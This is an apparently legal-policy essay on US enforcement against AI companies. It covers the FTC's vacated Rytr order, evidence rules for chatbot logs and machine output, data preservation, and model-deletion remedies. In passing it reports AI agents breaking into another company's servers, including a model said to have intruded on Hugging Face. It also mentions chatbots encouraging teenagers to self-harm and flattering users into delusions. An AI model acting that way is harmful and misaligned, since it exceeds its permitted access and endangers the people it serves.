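The central issue in the FTC's case against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, was the difference between what customers could do with the tool and what the FTC had shown they did. The FTC brought the case in September 2024, as part of a group of cases called Operation AI Comply, over a feature that wrote customer reviews. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the complaint alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews and that the feature's "likely only use" was to help produce fake ones. The FTC accused Rytr of giving others the means to deceive and of an unfair practice. Rytr settled without admitting liability, according to JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider*, and the December 2024 order banned it from offering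 any service that generates reviews or testimonials.

A year later the Commission, whose only members by then were Andrew Ferguson and Mark Meador, set the order aside. Ferguson had dissented from it in 2024. The two concluded in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the complaint did not describe a violation.

They recognised three situations in which a supplier is liable for its customers' deception: it gives them deceptive marketing material, it sells an inherently deceptive product, or it knows or has reason to know that they will use the product to deceive. The Commission found none of these in the complaint. The FTC had acknowledged that the tool had an honest use, writing a first draft for the customer to edit. It had counted the reviews that heavy users generated, but had not alleged that Rytr knew of any unlawful use, or even that anyone had published a review.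 On unfairness, the Commission found no facts showing that injury was likely and no evidence that the feature had almost no legitimate use.

Ferguson's dissent compared Rytr to the makers of pencils, printers and typewriters. The comparison is weak for the heaviest users, because nobody has personal experience of tens of thousands of products. But a fake review that stays in a Rytr account doesn't mislead shoppers. The FTC could have tested whether the reviews were posted by searching shopping sites for a sample of the generated text. It could then have asked what Rytr's staff knew about the accounts involved.

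The statute covers practices that are "likely to cause" injury, so an enforcer can act before anyone is harmed. The 2024 majority and the 2025 Commission disagreed about how much evidence it takes to show that injury is likely rather than merely possible. The 2024 majority inferred likely injury from the tool's purpose and the volume of use, while the 2025 Commission wanted facts about what customers did after using the tool.

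The 2025 decision is weak precedent. Rytr agreed to it, so nobody argued for keeping the order, and no court reviewed either decision. It was also the FTC's first action under the part of the president's AI Action Plan that directed the agency to look for orders that burden AI innovation, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* notes. A later Commission could return to the earlier view. States can adopt their own views, although many state consumer laws direct courts to give weight to the FTC's interpretations.

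The reasoning also helps some AI companies more than others. Rytr's tool could hurt people only through what its customers did with it. No customer is involved in this way when a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, or when a developer's own agents break into another company's servers. A developer whose customers use its model to write scam emails is in a position much closer to Rytr's, and an enforcer should expect to have to prove what the developer knew.

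### Authenticating system records

Company records count at trial only if the judge admits them. Federal courts apply the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2024), and most states have similar rules. The rules for the FTC's own hearings are looser, and the judge there can admit second-hand evidence if it is reliable enough that using it is fair.

A party that offers a record must authenticate it, which means showing that the record is what the party says it is. This takes only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to accept the point. For computer records, Rule 901(b)(9) lets a witness describe the system and show that it produces accurate results. Since December 2017, Rules 902(13) and 902(14) have let a qualified person sign a certificate instead of testifying in court, provided the other side gets notice and a chance to inspect. Rule 902(13) covers records that a system generates,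 and Rule 902(14) covers copies of data, which a technician usually verifies by comparing hashes.

*How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016) gives the example of a web server's automatic log, which the victim of an attack could use to prove that a hacker's address had repeatedly connected to the server. An AI agent's log of its own commands is much the same kind of record.

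Companies rarely succeed in disputing the authenticity of records they produced, because courts generally accept production as a sign that a document is genuine. An enforcer should still ask for a certificate with the logs. The affidavit that Alabama demanded from OpenAI covered how thoroughly the company had searched, not whether its logging software recorded events correctly. Screenshots from a user's family need more care, because a company can say that someone faked them. The simplest reply is to find the same conversation in the company's logs.

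A company's certificate that its chat records are authentic does not show who typed the messages. In *United States v. Browne* (2016), prosecutors had to connect a defendant to a Facebook account in the name "Billy Button". They relied on his admission that the account was his, testimony from victims who had met him, and a phone found at his home. An enforcer who alleges that a chatbot encouraged a 14-year-old to self-harm needs similar proof of the user's identity and age, because families share accounts and people lie about their age.

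Critics say that Rule 901(b)(9) confuses whether a record is genuine with whether it is accurate. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay, describes a memo to the federal rules committee warning that abolishing the rule could create problems for simple machine records.

### Is a model's reply hearsay?

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers as evidence that the statement is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker.

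The hearsay rule rarely protects a company from its own documents. Under Rule 801(d)(2), a party's statement is not hearsay when its opponent offers it, and this covers what employees say about their work while they hold the job. If a safety engineer messages a colleague that the self-harm filter misses half the cases, the enforcer can use the message to prove that it does. To use its own favourable reports the same way, the company needs an exception, usually the one in Rule 803(6) for records that a business routinely makes at the time of events, written by people with knowledge of them or based on what those people reported. An enforcer needs the same exception for reports by an outsider, such as Hugging Face's account of the intrusion.

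Former employees and independent evaluators do not normally speak for the company either. An amendment to Rule 801, which the Supreme Court brought into force on 1 December 2026, may help enforcers. Suppose an evaluator wrote in an email that a model was unsafe, then testified that it was fine. Previously, the jury could usually use the email only to doubt the testimony. Under the text that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) submitted for approval, the jury can also treat the email as evidence that the model was unsafe.

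A chatbot's reply is easier to admit as evidence than an email because the hearsay rule applies only to statements by people. An enforcer also usually offers a harmful reply to prove that the chatbot gave it, not that the advice was correct.

A user's messages to a chatbot can be hearsay because a person wrote them. If a user types that she is 14, the enforcer can offer the message to show that the company's system had received a warning about her age. To prove that she was 14, the enforcer needs her testimony or a birth certificate. The business records exception is unlikely to help. In *Browne*, the court held that the contents of Facebook chats were not Facebook's business records because Facebook neither checked nor relied on what its users wrote. A chatbot company does not check what its users write either.

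The harder case arises when the enforcer wants the jury to believe a machine's output. Suppose a language model classifies 100,000 conversations and labels 300 as encouraging self-harm. The hearsay rule does not exclude that count, but the labels may be wrong, and nobody can cross-examine the software.

### Experts and the stalled Rule 707

If an expert presents the figure of 300, Rule 702 applies. The enforcer must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and applies reliable methods reliably to the case. For a classifier, that means showing how often its labels agree with those of trained human reviewers on conversations like the ones in dispute.

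Rule 702 does not clearly apply if a technician who knows nothing about the software prints out the result. In May 2025 the federal rules committee voted 8-1, with the Justice Department dissenting, to seek comments on a new Rule 707, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The new rule would close this gap by requiring machine output to meet the same tests as an expert's opinion.

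The comments were mixed. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing rules on experts already handle complex computer analysis. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar said that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to advance it, as its chairman explained in a memorandum (Furman 2026, in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to lay the foundation for AI evidence, and would require notice to the other side.

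The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether it needs either rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* now describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that even if they revive it, Rule 707 could not take effect until more than three years after May 2026.

Enforcers can still learn from the draft, because a judge applying Rule 702 may well ask the questions in the draft's explanatory note. These include whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether a tester could reproduce the output, and whether the other side has had access to the system. Under the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that its reliability has not been proved. An expert can overcome this by describing the system's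 training and producing validation studies that show a low error rate. An agency that uses a language model to grade a company's chatbot will almost certainly need such studies, because nobody can fully explain how the grader works.

None of this would much affect the use of the chatbot's harmful replies as evidence, because the enforcer offers them as the conduct at issue, not as an opinion about it.

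### When the data is gone

A company must preserve relevant records once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, and an investigative subpoena or preservation letter usually makes that date clear. If the company later loses electronic data, a federal court applies Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The rule covers data that the company should have kept for the case but lost because it did not take reasonable steps to preserve it, if the data cannot be restored or replaced.

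If a company's loss of data harms the enforcer's case, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to repair the harm, such as letting the enforcer present evidence about the loss to the jury. The judge can tell the jury to presume that the data was unfavourable to the company, or decide the case against the company, only if the company intended to deprive the enforcer of the data. Even gross negligence is not enough.

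This makes routine deletion hard to punish. Suppose a chatbot company receives a preservation letter and lets its searchable 30-day tables expire anyway. If compressed copies survive, the company can argue it lost nothing. If none survive, the enforcer still has to prove intent to get the presumption. An enforcer is in a stronger position with a court order than with a letter, because Rule 37(b), which covers disobedience of discovery orders, does not expressly require intent.

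State courts follow their own rules, and some are stricter with companies. New York's highest court held in 2015 that if a party negligently loses relevant evidence, a jury may infer that the evidence was unfavourable to that party. Destroying records to obstruct a federal agency's investigation is also a federal crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison (18 U.S.C. § 1519).

### A worked example

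Suppose the FTC sues a company in federal court over an advertisement saying that its chatbot "always" directs users in crisis to help. The FTC has three pieces of evidence: 200 transcripts from early 2026 in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, a test report that the company's staff wrote before the advertisement ran, and the results of the FTC's own re-run of a frozen copy of the model.

The transcripts prove that the chatbot gave those replies to actual users, which is enough to disprove the claim that it "always" directs people to help. If the company had said only that it designed the chatbot to do so, 200 failures among millions of conversations would not contradict it. The company will say that some users were writing fiction or trying to defeat the safeguards, and that a few people account for many of the transcripts. The FTC should have reviewers remove the doubtful ones before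 trial, because dropping 40 transcripts would hurt its case less than having a defence lawyer discredit two in front of a jury. The transcripts don't show how common such replies are, because the FTC found them through complaints.

Suppose the test report records that the model encouraged self-harm in 3% of simulated crisis conversations. The report proves what the company knew before it made its claim, and Rule 801(d)(2) lets the FTC use it. The company might claim that the report is privileged, but that argument is weak for an ordinary pre-release test. It has a better argument if the testers chose unusually difficult prompts, or if engineers fixed the problem before release. To answer the argument that the problem was fixed, the FTC needs the records of every change between the tested version and the version the public used.

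In the re-run, FTC staff sent 500 prompts to the model 20 times each and judged 210 of the 10,000 replies harmful, or 2.1%. This shows that the failures were not isolated accidents and gives the FTC a rate it can explain to a jury. An expert must present the rate, and the company will question both the arithmetic and whether the version and settings match those that users had. If the 10,000 replies were independent, the margin of error would put the true rate between about 1.8% and 2.4%. But if all the harmful replies came from 15 prompts that each failed 14 times out of 20, the FTC has only 500 independent observations, and the range widens to between about 1% and 3%. An expert who reported the narrower range could lose credibility on everything else. The FTC must also keep every prompt, reply and setting, because the duty to preserve evidence applies to it too.

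The FTC would probably win a deception case on this evidence, because the claim was absolute, the company had reason to know it was false, and the FTC does not have to prove injury.

An unfairness case would be much harder to prove. The FTC has not shown that the replies injured anyone or were likely to. It would need testimony from users or their families, and from a clinician who could say how far such encouragement raises the risk of self-harm. It would also need evidence on whether users or parents could have avoided the harm, and on how the chatbot helped other people in crisis.

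The FTC also has yet to explain the gap between its figures. If 400,000 conversations in the period involved a user in crisis, the 200 transcripts would be 0.05% of them, while the re-run's rate of 2.1% would mean about 8,400 harmful conversations. The FTC may have found only a small share of the cases, or its prompts may be much harder than what users type. It could find out by reviewing a random sample of 2,000 crisis conversations, which should contain about 42 harmful ones if the re-run's rate holds for real conversations and only one if the transcripts are nearly complete.

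## When can an agency order a model deleted?

When an agency proves that a company misused data, or settles the case, the usual remedies are a payment, deletion of the data and a promise by the company to change its practices. But a model trained on the data still works after the data is deleted, so a company that gives up only the data may keep most of what it gained. Since 2019 the FTC has sometimes required companies to delete the models too. Its officials call this algorithmic disgorgement, after the remedy that makes a wrongdoer give up profits.

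So far, the FTC has obtained deletion orders against companies that agreed to them or did not object. Nobody knows whether it could get one over a large developer's objection, and in 2026 it has seemed less interested in testing this.

### The reasoning and the legal basis

Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner who promoted the remedy, argued that companies that collect data illegally "should not be able to profit from either the data or any algorithm" they build with it. In a 2021 interview for Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*, she said she wanted to change the incentives that lead companies to collect such data. A fine changes those incentives only if it is large enough. An agency can rarely calculate what a set of photos or voice recordings was worth to the company that trained on it, and it doesn't need to if it orders the model deleted.

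Another reason to delete a model, unrelated to profit, is that it can go on causing harm after its training data is gone (Wilf-Townsend, 2025, *The Deletion Remedy*). Researchers have extracted more than 10,000 passages of training text, word for word, from ChatGPT. A model can also use what it learned from some people's data to guess other people's health, religion or sexual orientation.

Slaughter based the FTC's authority on its "power to order relief reasonably tailored to the violation", according to *Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a newsletter from the law firm Mintz. The FTC can order a company to stop an unfair or deceptive practice after its own administrative hearing. Under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, it can also ask a federal court for a permanent injunction. The court weighs the interests of the parties and the public, and the FTC does not have to show irreparable harm.

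The FTC has less power to collect money than to order deletion. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about a payday lender, the Supreme Court held that Section 13(b) does not let the agency recover money that a company has already made from a violation. The FTC can still seek civil penalties in some cases, but generally not for a first deception.

Wilf-Townsend thinks the AMG decision does not affect model deletion, because deletion involves no money and prevents future use of the model instead of reversing past gains. That is probably right when the model would go on exposing or profiling people. A company would have a better argument if its model was harmless and the agency only wanted to take a benefit away from the company, because that is close to what the Court said Section 13(b) does not allow. The term "disgorgement" helps the company make this argument, which is one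 reason to prefer "model deletion".

In a review of Wilf-Townsend's article and a related one by Christina Lee for the online journal Jotwell, law professor Margot Kaminski suggests that the FTC's commissioners may have been building a replacement for the money remedies they had lost. Her explanation fits the dates of the later orders better than those of the first two, since the FTC issued one in 2019 and announced the other three months before the AMG decision.

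### The orders from 2019 to 2023

The first order was against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected information on more than 50 million Facebook users through an app. The app told people it would not collect identifiable information, but it recorded their Facebook user IDs. The company reportedly used the data to build psychological profiles of voters. The FTC ordered it to delete the data and any work product, "including any algorithms or equations", that originated from the data "in whole or in part". Cambridge Analytica had shut down the year before and did not contest the order, so the order mattered mainly because later ones reused its wording.

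Everalbum, the maker of the photo storage app Ever, was still operating when the FTC brought its case. In 2017 it added a feature that grouped photos by the faces in them, and it used customers' photos to train its own facial recognition system. The FTC alleged that the company told users it would not apply facial recognition unless they turned it on, although it was on automatically for most users, who could not turn it off until April 2019. The FTC also alleged that the company kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The May 2021 order required Everalbum to delete those photos and the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without consent. It also gave the company 90 days to delete any model developed "in whole or in part" with its users' biometric information. The company, by then renamed Paravision, confirmed the deletion in a compliance report in January 2022.

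The World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement* welcomed the deletion of Everalbum's models, since a company that keeps such a model also keeps what it gained from its misconduct. But the public evidence that the models were deleted is mainly the company's own statement.

The third case concerned Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight, owned by WW International (formerly Weight Watchers). The FTC alleged that the app had collected children's information without properly notifying their parents or obtaining their consent, in violation of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), and had kept it longer than necessary. In March 2022 WW agreed to delete the data from accounts without verified consent, along with any models it had developed with children's data from the app. It also accepted a civil penalty, which the FTC can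 obtain for COPPA violations. Edmodo, an online education company, agreed to similar terms on model deletion in 2023.

In 2023 the FTC accused Ring, Amazon's home camera business, of giving hundreds of employees and contractors access to customers' videos, including some from bedrooms and children's nurseries. Ring had to delete recordings and face data from before March 2018, as well as models developed from reviewing the recordings, unless deleting a model was "technically infeasible". That exception could matter a great deal for a large and complicated system, because the company knows far better than the FTC what is feasible.

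In the case over Amazon's Alexa voice assistant, the FTC alleged that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings to train its speech recognition and misled parents about deleting them. The order required Amazon to delete data, including children's data, voice recordings and location data, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Algorithm disgorgement*. It also barred Amazon from using that data to create or improve models in the future. Some commentators have described this as model deletion, but Amazon could keep the models it had already trained, as Wilf-Townsend points out.

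In December 2023 the FTC announced a settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had bought facial recognition technology from two vendors to spot suspected shoplifters. The system matched a Black woman to a picture that staff had described as "a white lady with blonde hair", and an employee stopped and searched a child after another false match. The FTC called the use of the system unfair but did not allege that Rite Aid had collected its images illegally. Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition and to delete the photos and videos from the system and any models derived from them. It also had to tell third parties that had received the images to do the same, and to keep the FTC informed.

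The Rite Aid order might not have applied to the software that made the mistakes. It covered models built from Rite Aid's images, so it included a vendor's model only if the vendor had trained on those images. Rite Aid could not compel the vendors, which were not parties to the settlement.

The FTC continued to use the remedy in 2024 and early 2025, mostly against companies that sold or shared sensitive data, such as the location data firms X-Mode, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla. But the orders tended to come late. The Ring order, for example, came more than five years after the last recordings it covered. A company loses very little by deleting a model that it has profited from for several years and already replaced.

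### Why courts have hardly tested the remedy

Every FTC deletion order up to early 2025 came from a settlement, except the uncontested one against Cambridge Analytica. Federal judges approved several of the settlements, but a judge reviewing an agreed order does not hear the company dispute the FTC's power to demand it. Wilf-Townsend found no court ruling on the remedy as of 2025, and no agency guidance on when to use it. In 2022 the FTC raised the idea of writing the remedy, known as algorithmic disgorgement, into a regulation, but no such regulation existed when Wilf-Townsend's article appeared.

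Small companies had good reason to settle. Fighting the FTC is expensive, and Ever's facial recognition system was worth far less than a leading chatbot. A developer whose revenue depends on one family of models would probably keep litigating as long as it could, and the FTC would have to defend its standard wording in court for the first time.

### The "no bad bytes" problem

The phrase "in whole or in part" would be the hardest part of the FTC's usual wording to defend. Wilf-Townsend calls it a "no bad bytes" rule, because a single unlawful document in the training data would be enough to require the model's deletion. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The complete works of Shakespeare come to about 1.2 million tokens, or 0.000009% of that. If training on Shakespeare were unlawful, the FTC's usual wording would require OpenAI to delete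 a model that would write software and translate documents almost as well without his works in its training data.

Unlike an order to delete a model, ordinary disgorgement takes only the profit that came from the wrong, and the claimant has to offer at least a reasonable estimate of that profit. Wilf-Townsend worries most about private lawsuits, in which someone with a claim over one 500-word blog post could threaten a company's main asset and demand a large settlement. Public enforcers have less reason to make such threats, but they also have less room to correct a mistaken order. A private plaintiff who wins a deletion order can agree not to enforce it in return for payment, but an agency that did the same would in effect be selling permission to keep the proceeds of a violation.

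He proposes that courts first estimate how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion is usually appropriate. If not, the court should ask whether the company knew it was breaking the law, how much harm the model would continue to cause, who else depends on it, and whether a narrower order would be enough. He compares the innocent developer to a landowner who mistakenly builds slightly over a neighbour's boundary. Courts often let the building stand and make the owner pay for the land. A company that knew it was breaking the law deserves less sympathy. The FTC said that Amazon repeatedly discovered over several years that it was failing to delete Alexa users' location data, and did not fix the problem.

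Kaminski objects that valuing the data's contribution would bring back the difficulty that made deletion attractive. But rough estimates would often be enough. Cambridge Analytica's tools apparently depended on the Facebook data, while one blog post contributes almost nothing to a large language model. The hard cases fall in between, particularly when a company fine-tunes a model on a small but valuable dataset.

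Suppose a company fine-tunes a general-purpose model into a companion chatbot using children's conversations that it had no right to keep. The conversations may be a tiny share of the product's training text but account for most of its commercial appeal. An agency could order the company to delete the fine-tuned version and let it keep the general model, which was not trained on the conversations. This order would be much easier to justify than one covering both models, and the company could comply in an afternoon if it had kept the general model's weights.

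### Unlawful data and harmful use

*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) argues that the term "algorithmic disgorgement" now covers two remedies. Data-based deletion applies when a company broke the law in gathering the training data, whatever the model does. Use-based deletion applies when a model causes harm, even if the company obtained all its data lawfully. The FTC's early orders were data-based. Rite Aid fell somewhere in between, because the company broke the law in how it used a system, but the order covered the images it had collected and the models derived from them.

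Data-based deletion rests on the idea that nobody should profit from a wrong. Lee compares it to the rule that keeps unlawfully seized evidence, and anything the police found because of it, out of a criminal trial. Courts make exceptions to that rule, for example when the police would have found the evidence anyway. By analogy, a developer could argue that its model would have been just as good with lawful data, but the FTC's standard wording does not allow for this argument.

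Use-based deletion is closer to a product recall, which depends on whether the product is dangerous and not on whether the maker did anything wrong. But in a recall, a regulator may accept a warning label or a repair, and insist that a company stop selling the product only if those are not enough. Lee sees the lack of such steps as a weakness of deletion. She also points out that many companies build products on models that someone else trained, so deleting a widely used model could disrupt thousands of harmless applications, while the company that misused it might switch to another model. She accepts that deletion may be justified if the offence is egregious or the potential harm is very large.

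Supporters of model deletion reply that it is meant to be severe. Jevan Hutson and Ben Winters argue that large technology companies have more information and power than law enforcement, and that strict enforcement helps correct the imbalance. This argument is strong for companies that repeatedly and knowingly take data, since they may treat fines as a cost of business. It is less convincing for a chatbot trained on lawful data that turns out to flatter users into delusions. The company could withdraw that version the same day, restore an earlier one, and keep the faulty weights for investigators to study. Deleting the weights as well would do little more for users and would destroy evidence.

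### Why a developer cannot simply take the data out

Staff can find and erase a person's record in a database, but they cannot erase a training example from a neural network in the same way, because training spreads the influence of every example across the same weights. A developer who has to remove one source's influence from a model trained on mixed data has three main options.

| Option | What the developer does | Main drawback | How an agency could check |
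|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Trains a new model without the data | Cost and time | Compare the list of training data for the new run with the list of tainted data |
| Machine unlearning | Adjusts the finished weights so that the model behaves as if it had never seen the data | Some of the information may remain | Have experts try to recover it, with access to the weights |
| Filtering | Leaves the model alone and blocks certain inputs or outputs | The company keeps whatever the data added to the model | Send the product test messages |

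Retraining is the only one of the three that reliably removes the data's influence. It can be very expensive. By one estimate, training GPT-4 cost about $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $191 million. A developer may be able to save money by restarting from a copy of the weights it saved before the tainted data went in. It can also prepare by training separate parts of a system on separate portions of the data, so that it has to retrain only one part. Training in parts is harder with a large language model than with a small classifier, and it can make the system less accurate.

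Research on dangerous knowledge suggests that leaving data out of training is much more thorough than trying to remove its effects afterward. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained language models of about seven billion weights on text from which they had removed material relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted relearning the subject even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about it. The comparison methods, which developers apply to a finished model, failed more than ten times sooner. These experiments did not concern privacy or copyright, but the technical question is much the same.

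Unlearning is cheaper, but it may hide information instead of removing it. In a 2025 conference paper, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. After unlearning, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. When the researchers stored the weights at lower precision, a routine form of compression that makes a model cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%. An agency that accepted unlearning as compliance would therefore need to test the model after compression and further training.

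Which option is good enough depends on the order's purpose. If a chatbot recites people's home addresses, a filter may prevent nearly all the harm, and courts are supposed to choose injunctions no broader than necessary. If a company took millions of photographs to make its facial recognition more accurate, a filter doesn't remedy the violation, because the system stays just as accurate. Unlearning might not help much either, because it can make a model forget particular faces without weakening its general ability to recognise faces, which is what the company sells.

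None of these options reaches copies that other people already have. If a developer has published a model's weights, a court order to delete them binds the developer but not the people who downloaded them.

### The records an order depends on

An agency that orders a company to delete every model trained on certain data has to know which models those are, and the company's own engineers may not know. They may have merged the data into a larger dataset years ago, trained several models on it, fine-tuned one for a customer, and used another to generate artificial examples for training a third. Whether the third model counts as developed "in part" from the original data is a legal question, and nobody can raise it without a record of these steps.

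Such records, which show where data came from and where it went, are known as provenance records. An investigator should ask for them before negotiating a settlement, when the agency can still use a civil investigative demand (CID) to get sworn answers. The most useful ones are:

- the date and source of each delivery of the data, and every dataset into which staff copied it;
- the list of datasets used in each training and fine-tuning run, with the saved versions that resulted;
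- the products that used each version, with dates;
- every outside company that received the data or a model trained on it.

Under the existing wording, careless record-keeping might shorten the list of models that a company must delete. Wilf-Townsend notes that developers often buy or download datasets that others compiled, with incomplete or mistaken descriptions of their contents. A company could honestly certify that it had found no affected models because it had never kept track of them. An agency could counter this in the settlement by treating every model trained after the data arrived as affected unless the company shows otherwise. That would be harsh on a small firm with one careless engineer, but it would give companies a reason to keep records.

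A deletion order can also conflict with a demand to preserve evidence. In August 2026, fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all materials on the model that broke into Hugging Face. If the FTC ordered OpenAI to delete that model, the states could lose evidence, so any order would have to wait until their cases ended or leave a sealed copy with someone other than the company's product staff.

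### OkCupid, Clarifai and the FTC's retreat

On 30 March 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador told a privacy conference that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". He said that all options remained available but that a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem". In *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, Hughes and Whitford (2026) concluded that deletion could "go by the wayside" and noted that the FTC had not required any deletion in its $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy.

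The same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. The case closely fits the conduct that Slaughter had in mind. In 2014 the founder of Clarifai, a facial recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested, asked one of them for data, and OkCupid handed over nearly three million users' photos with demographic and location information. According to Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026), the FTC alleged that OkCupid's privacy policy did not allow it to share data with Clarifai.

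The FTC accused OkCupid of deceiving its users. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC takes enforcement action against two dating sites* reports that the agency also alleged that the companies had concealed the arrangement and tried to obstruct its investigation. The FTC had opened that investigation after a 2019 newspaper article and had gone to court to enforce its CIDs. In the settlement, the companies agreed only not to misrepresent their privacy practices. They paid nothing, and no one was required to delete data or models.

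Clarifai deleted them anyway. It certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data, and nine days later it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Clarifai said it had not shared the data with anyone else, but it did not answer questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* notes that nobody outside the company knows whether models derived from the deleted ones survive elsewhere.

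The deletion came about 12 years after Clarifai received the photos, and the only assurance about the models is a letter or statement to a congressional office. If that assurance proved false, the FTC could not accuse Clarifai of violating an order, because there is none. Trahan called the news a step in the right direction and said the FTC should never have settled for less. An FTC spokesperson dismissed the matter as "a completely baseless issue manufactured by Democrats".

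Meador's test, that a remedy should solve the problem, is sensible. The problem in the OkCupid case was at Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing and could not easily put under an order. Deleting OkCupid's own files would not have solved it, since users had given OkCupid their photos willingly. But the FTC could have asked OkCupid to tell Clarifai to delete the photos and any models derived from them, as the Rite Aid settlement had required Rite Aid to tell recipients of its images. This would have put almost no burden on either company, and Clarifai's later conduct suggests that it would have agreed to delete them.

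One settlement does not establish a policy, and the Alexa order shows that the FTC did not always seek deletion before 2026 either. Still, the agency is fairly clearly moving away from deletion orders. It had already set aside its order against the writing tool Rytr on the grounds that the order burdened AI innovation. Meador also said the FTC did not want to regulate privacy through settlements and would publish guidance instead. Guidance may persuade careful companies, but it would not force a company that ignored it to delete a model.

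### States and private plaintiffs

Texas sought deletion before most other states had considered it. It sued Meta in 2022 for running facial recognition on photos users uploaded to Facebook, and asked the court to make the company destroy any neural network "trained or improved" with biometric data unlawfully captured in Texas. The parties settled in 2024 before the court ruled on that request, and the settlement did not include deletion.

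Private plaintiffs in copyright cases have a firmer legal basis for seeking deletion. Under 17 U.S.C. § 503, a court may order the destruction of articles "by means of which" someone could make infringing copies. The New York Times relies on this provision in its suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, asking the court to order the destruction of every GPT model that incorporates its articles. By February 2024, plaintiffs had explicitly requested the destruction of models in four of 16 copyright complaints against generative AI companies. The statute permits destruction but does not require it, so even a winning plaintiff has no right to it. Courts apply the usual test for an injunction, which includes the hardship to the defendant and the public interest. In the Times case, a judge would have to consider the very large number of people who use ChatGPT for purposes unconnected with the newspaper.

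The mother who sued Character Technologies over her teenage son's death asked for deletion on both grounds that Lee distinguishes. She alleged that the company had trained its models on her son's intimate conversations and that the chatbot was dangerous in foreseeable use. The proportion problem applies to the first argument, because one user's conversations are a small part of any such model's training data. The second argument avoids that problem, but a plaintiff who makes it has to explain why withdrawing or repairing the chatbot would not be enough.

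Regulators abroad have gone further. In January 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator found that personal information on about 40 million users of the payment service KakaoPay had reached Alipay without proper consent. It ordered Alipay to destroy a model it had built with the data to rate users' risk of running short of funds. Like Cambridge Analytica's models, this one had a narrow purpose and depended on unlawfully obtained data, so Wilf-Townsend's test would probably have allowed the order.

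American states are now considering which remedies to seek in chatbot cases. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Technology Remedies* (2026), a guide to remedies for harm from social media and chatbots, draws on a review of nearly 100 earlier remedies and on consultation with state attorneys general's offices. In the podcast episode *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Lee (2026) discuss alternatives to deletion, including injunctions, fine-tuning and changing a model's outputs after it produces them.

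In their suits against Character Technologies and OpenAI, Kentucky and California complain mainly about how the companies' systems behave and what the companies said about them, not about unlawfully gathered training data. A court could order a company to correct its claims, add safeguards, or keep a version off the market until it passes specified tests. Because these orders would not delete the model, the court could supervise the changes and impose stricter ones if they failed.

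## Do enforcement agencies have the staff and tools to use what they obtain?

An enforcer that obtains 100,000 chatbot conversations has to analyse them, and a court that orders a company to repair its chatbot will expect the enforcer to check the repair. Both jobs need engineers and statisticians, but most consumer protection investigators are lawyers. The FTC is the easiest agency to assess because it publishes detailed budgets.

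### The FTC's budget and staff

The FTC's budget fell by about a tenth in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. The staff figures below are full-time equivalents, so two half-time employees count as one. The 2027 figures come from the FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, and the planned staff for 2026 comes from its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025). The other figures come from the FTC's published history.

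| Fiscal year | Budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 (requested) | $426.7 million | 1,183 |
| 2026 | $383.6 million | 1,100 planned |
| 2025 | $425.7 million | 1,225 |
| 2024 | $425.7 million | 1,292 |
| 2023 | $430 million | 1,217 |
| 2019 | $310 million | 1,101 |

The 2025 figure doesn't show the full loss because it averages the whole year. The FTC Office of Inspector General's *FY 2025 Report on the FTC's Top Management and Performance Challenges* (2026) puts departures that year at about 250, nearly double the usual number, after the agency paid people to leave. The FTC hired three lawyers between January and September 2025. By February 2026 it was trying to hire 15 more, along with 10 paralegals and seven statisticians.

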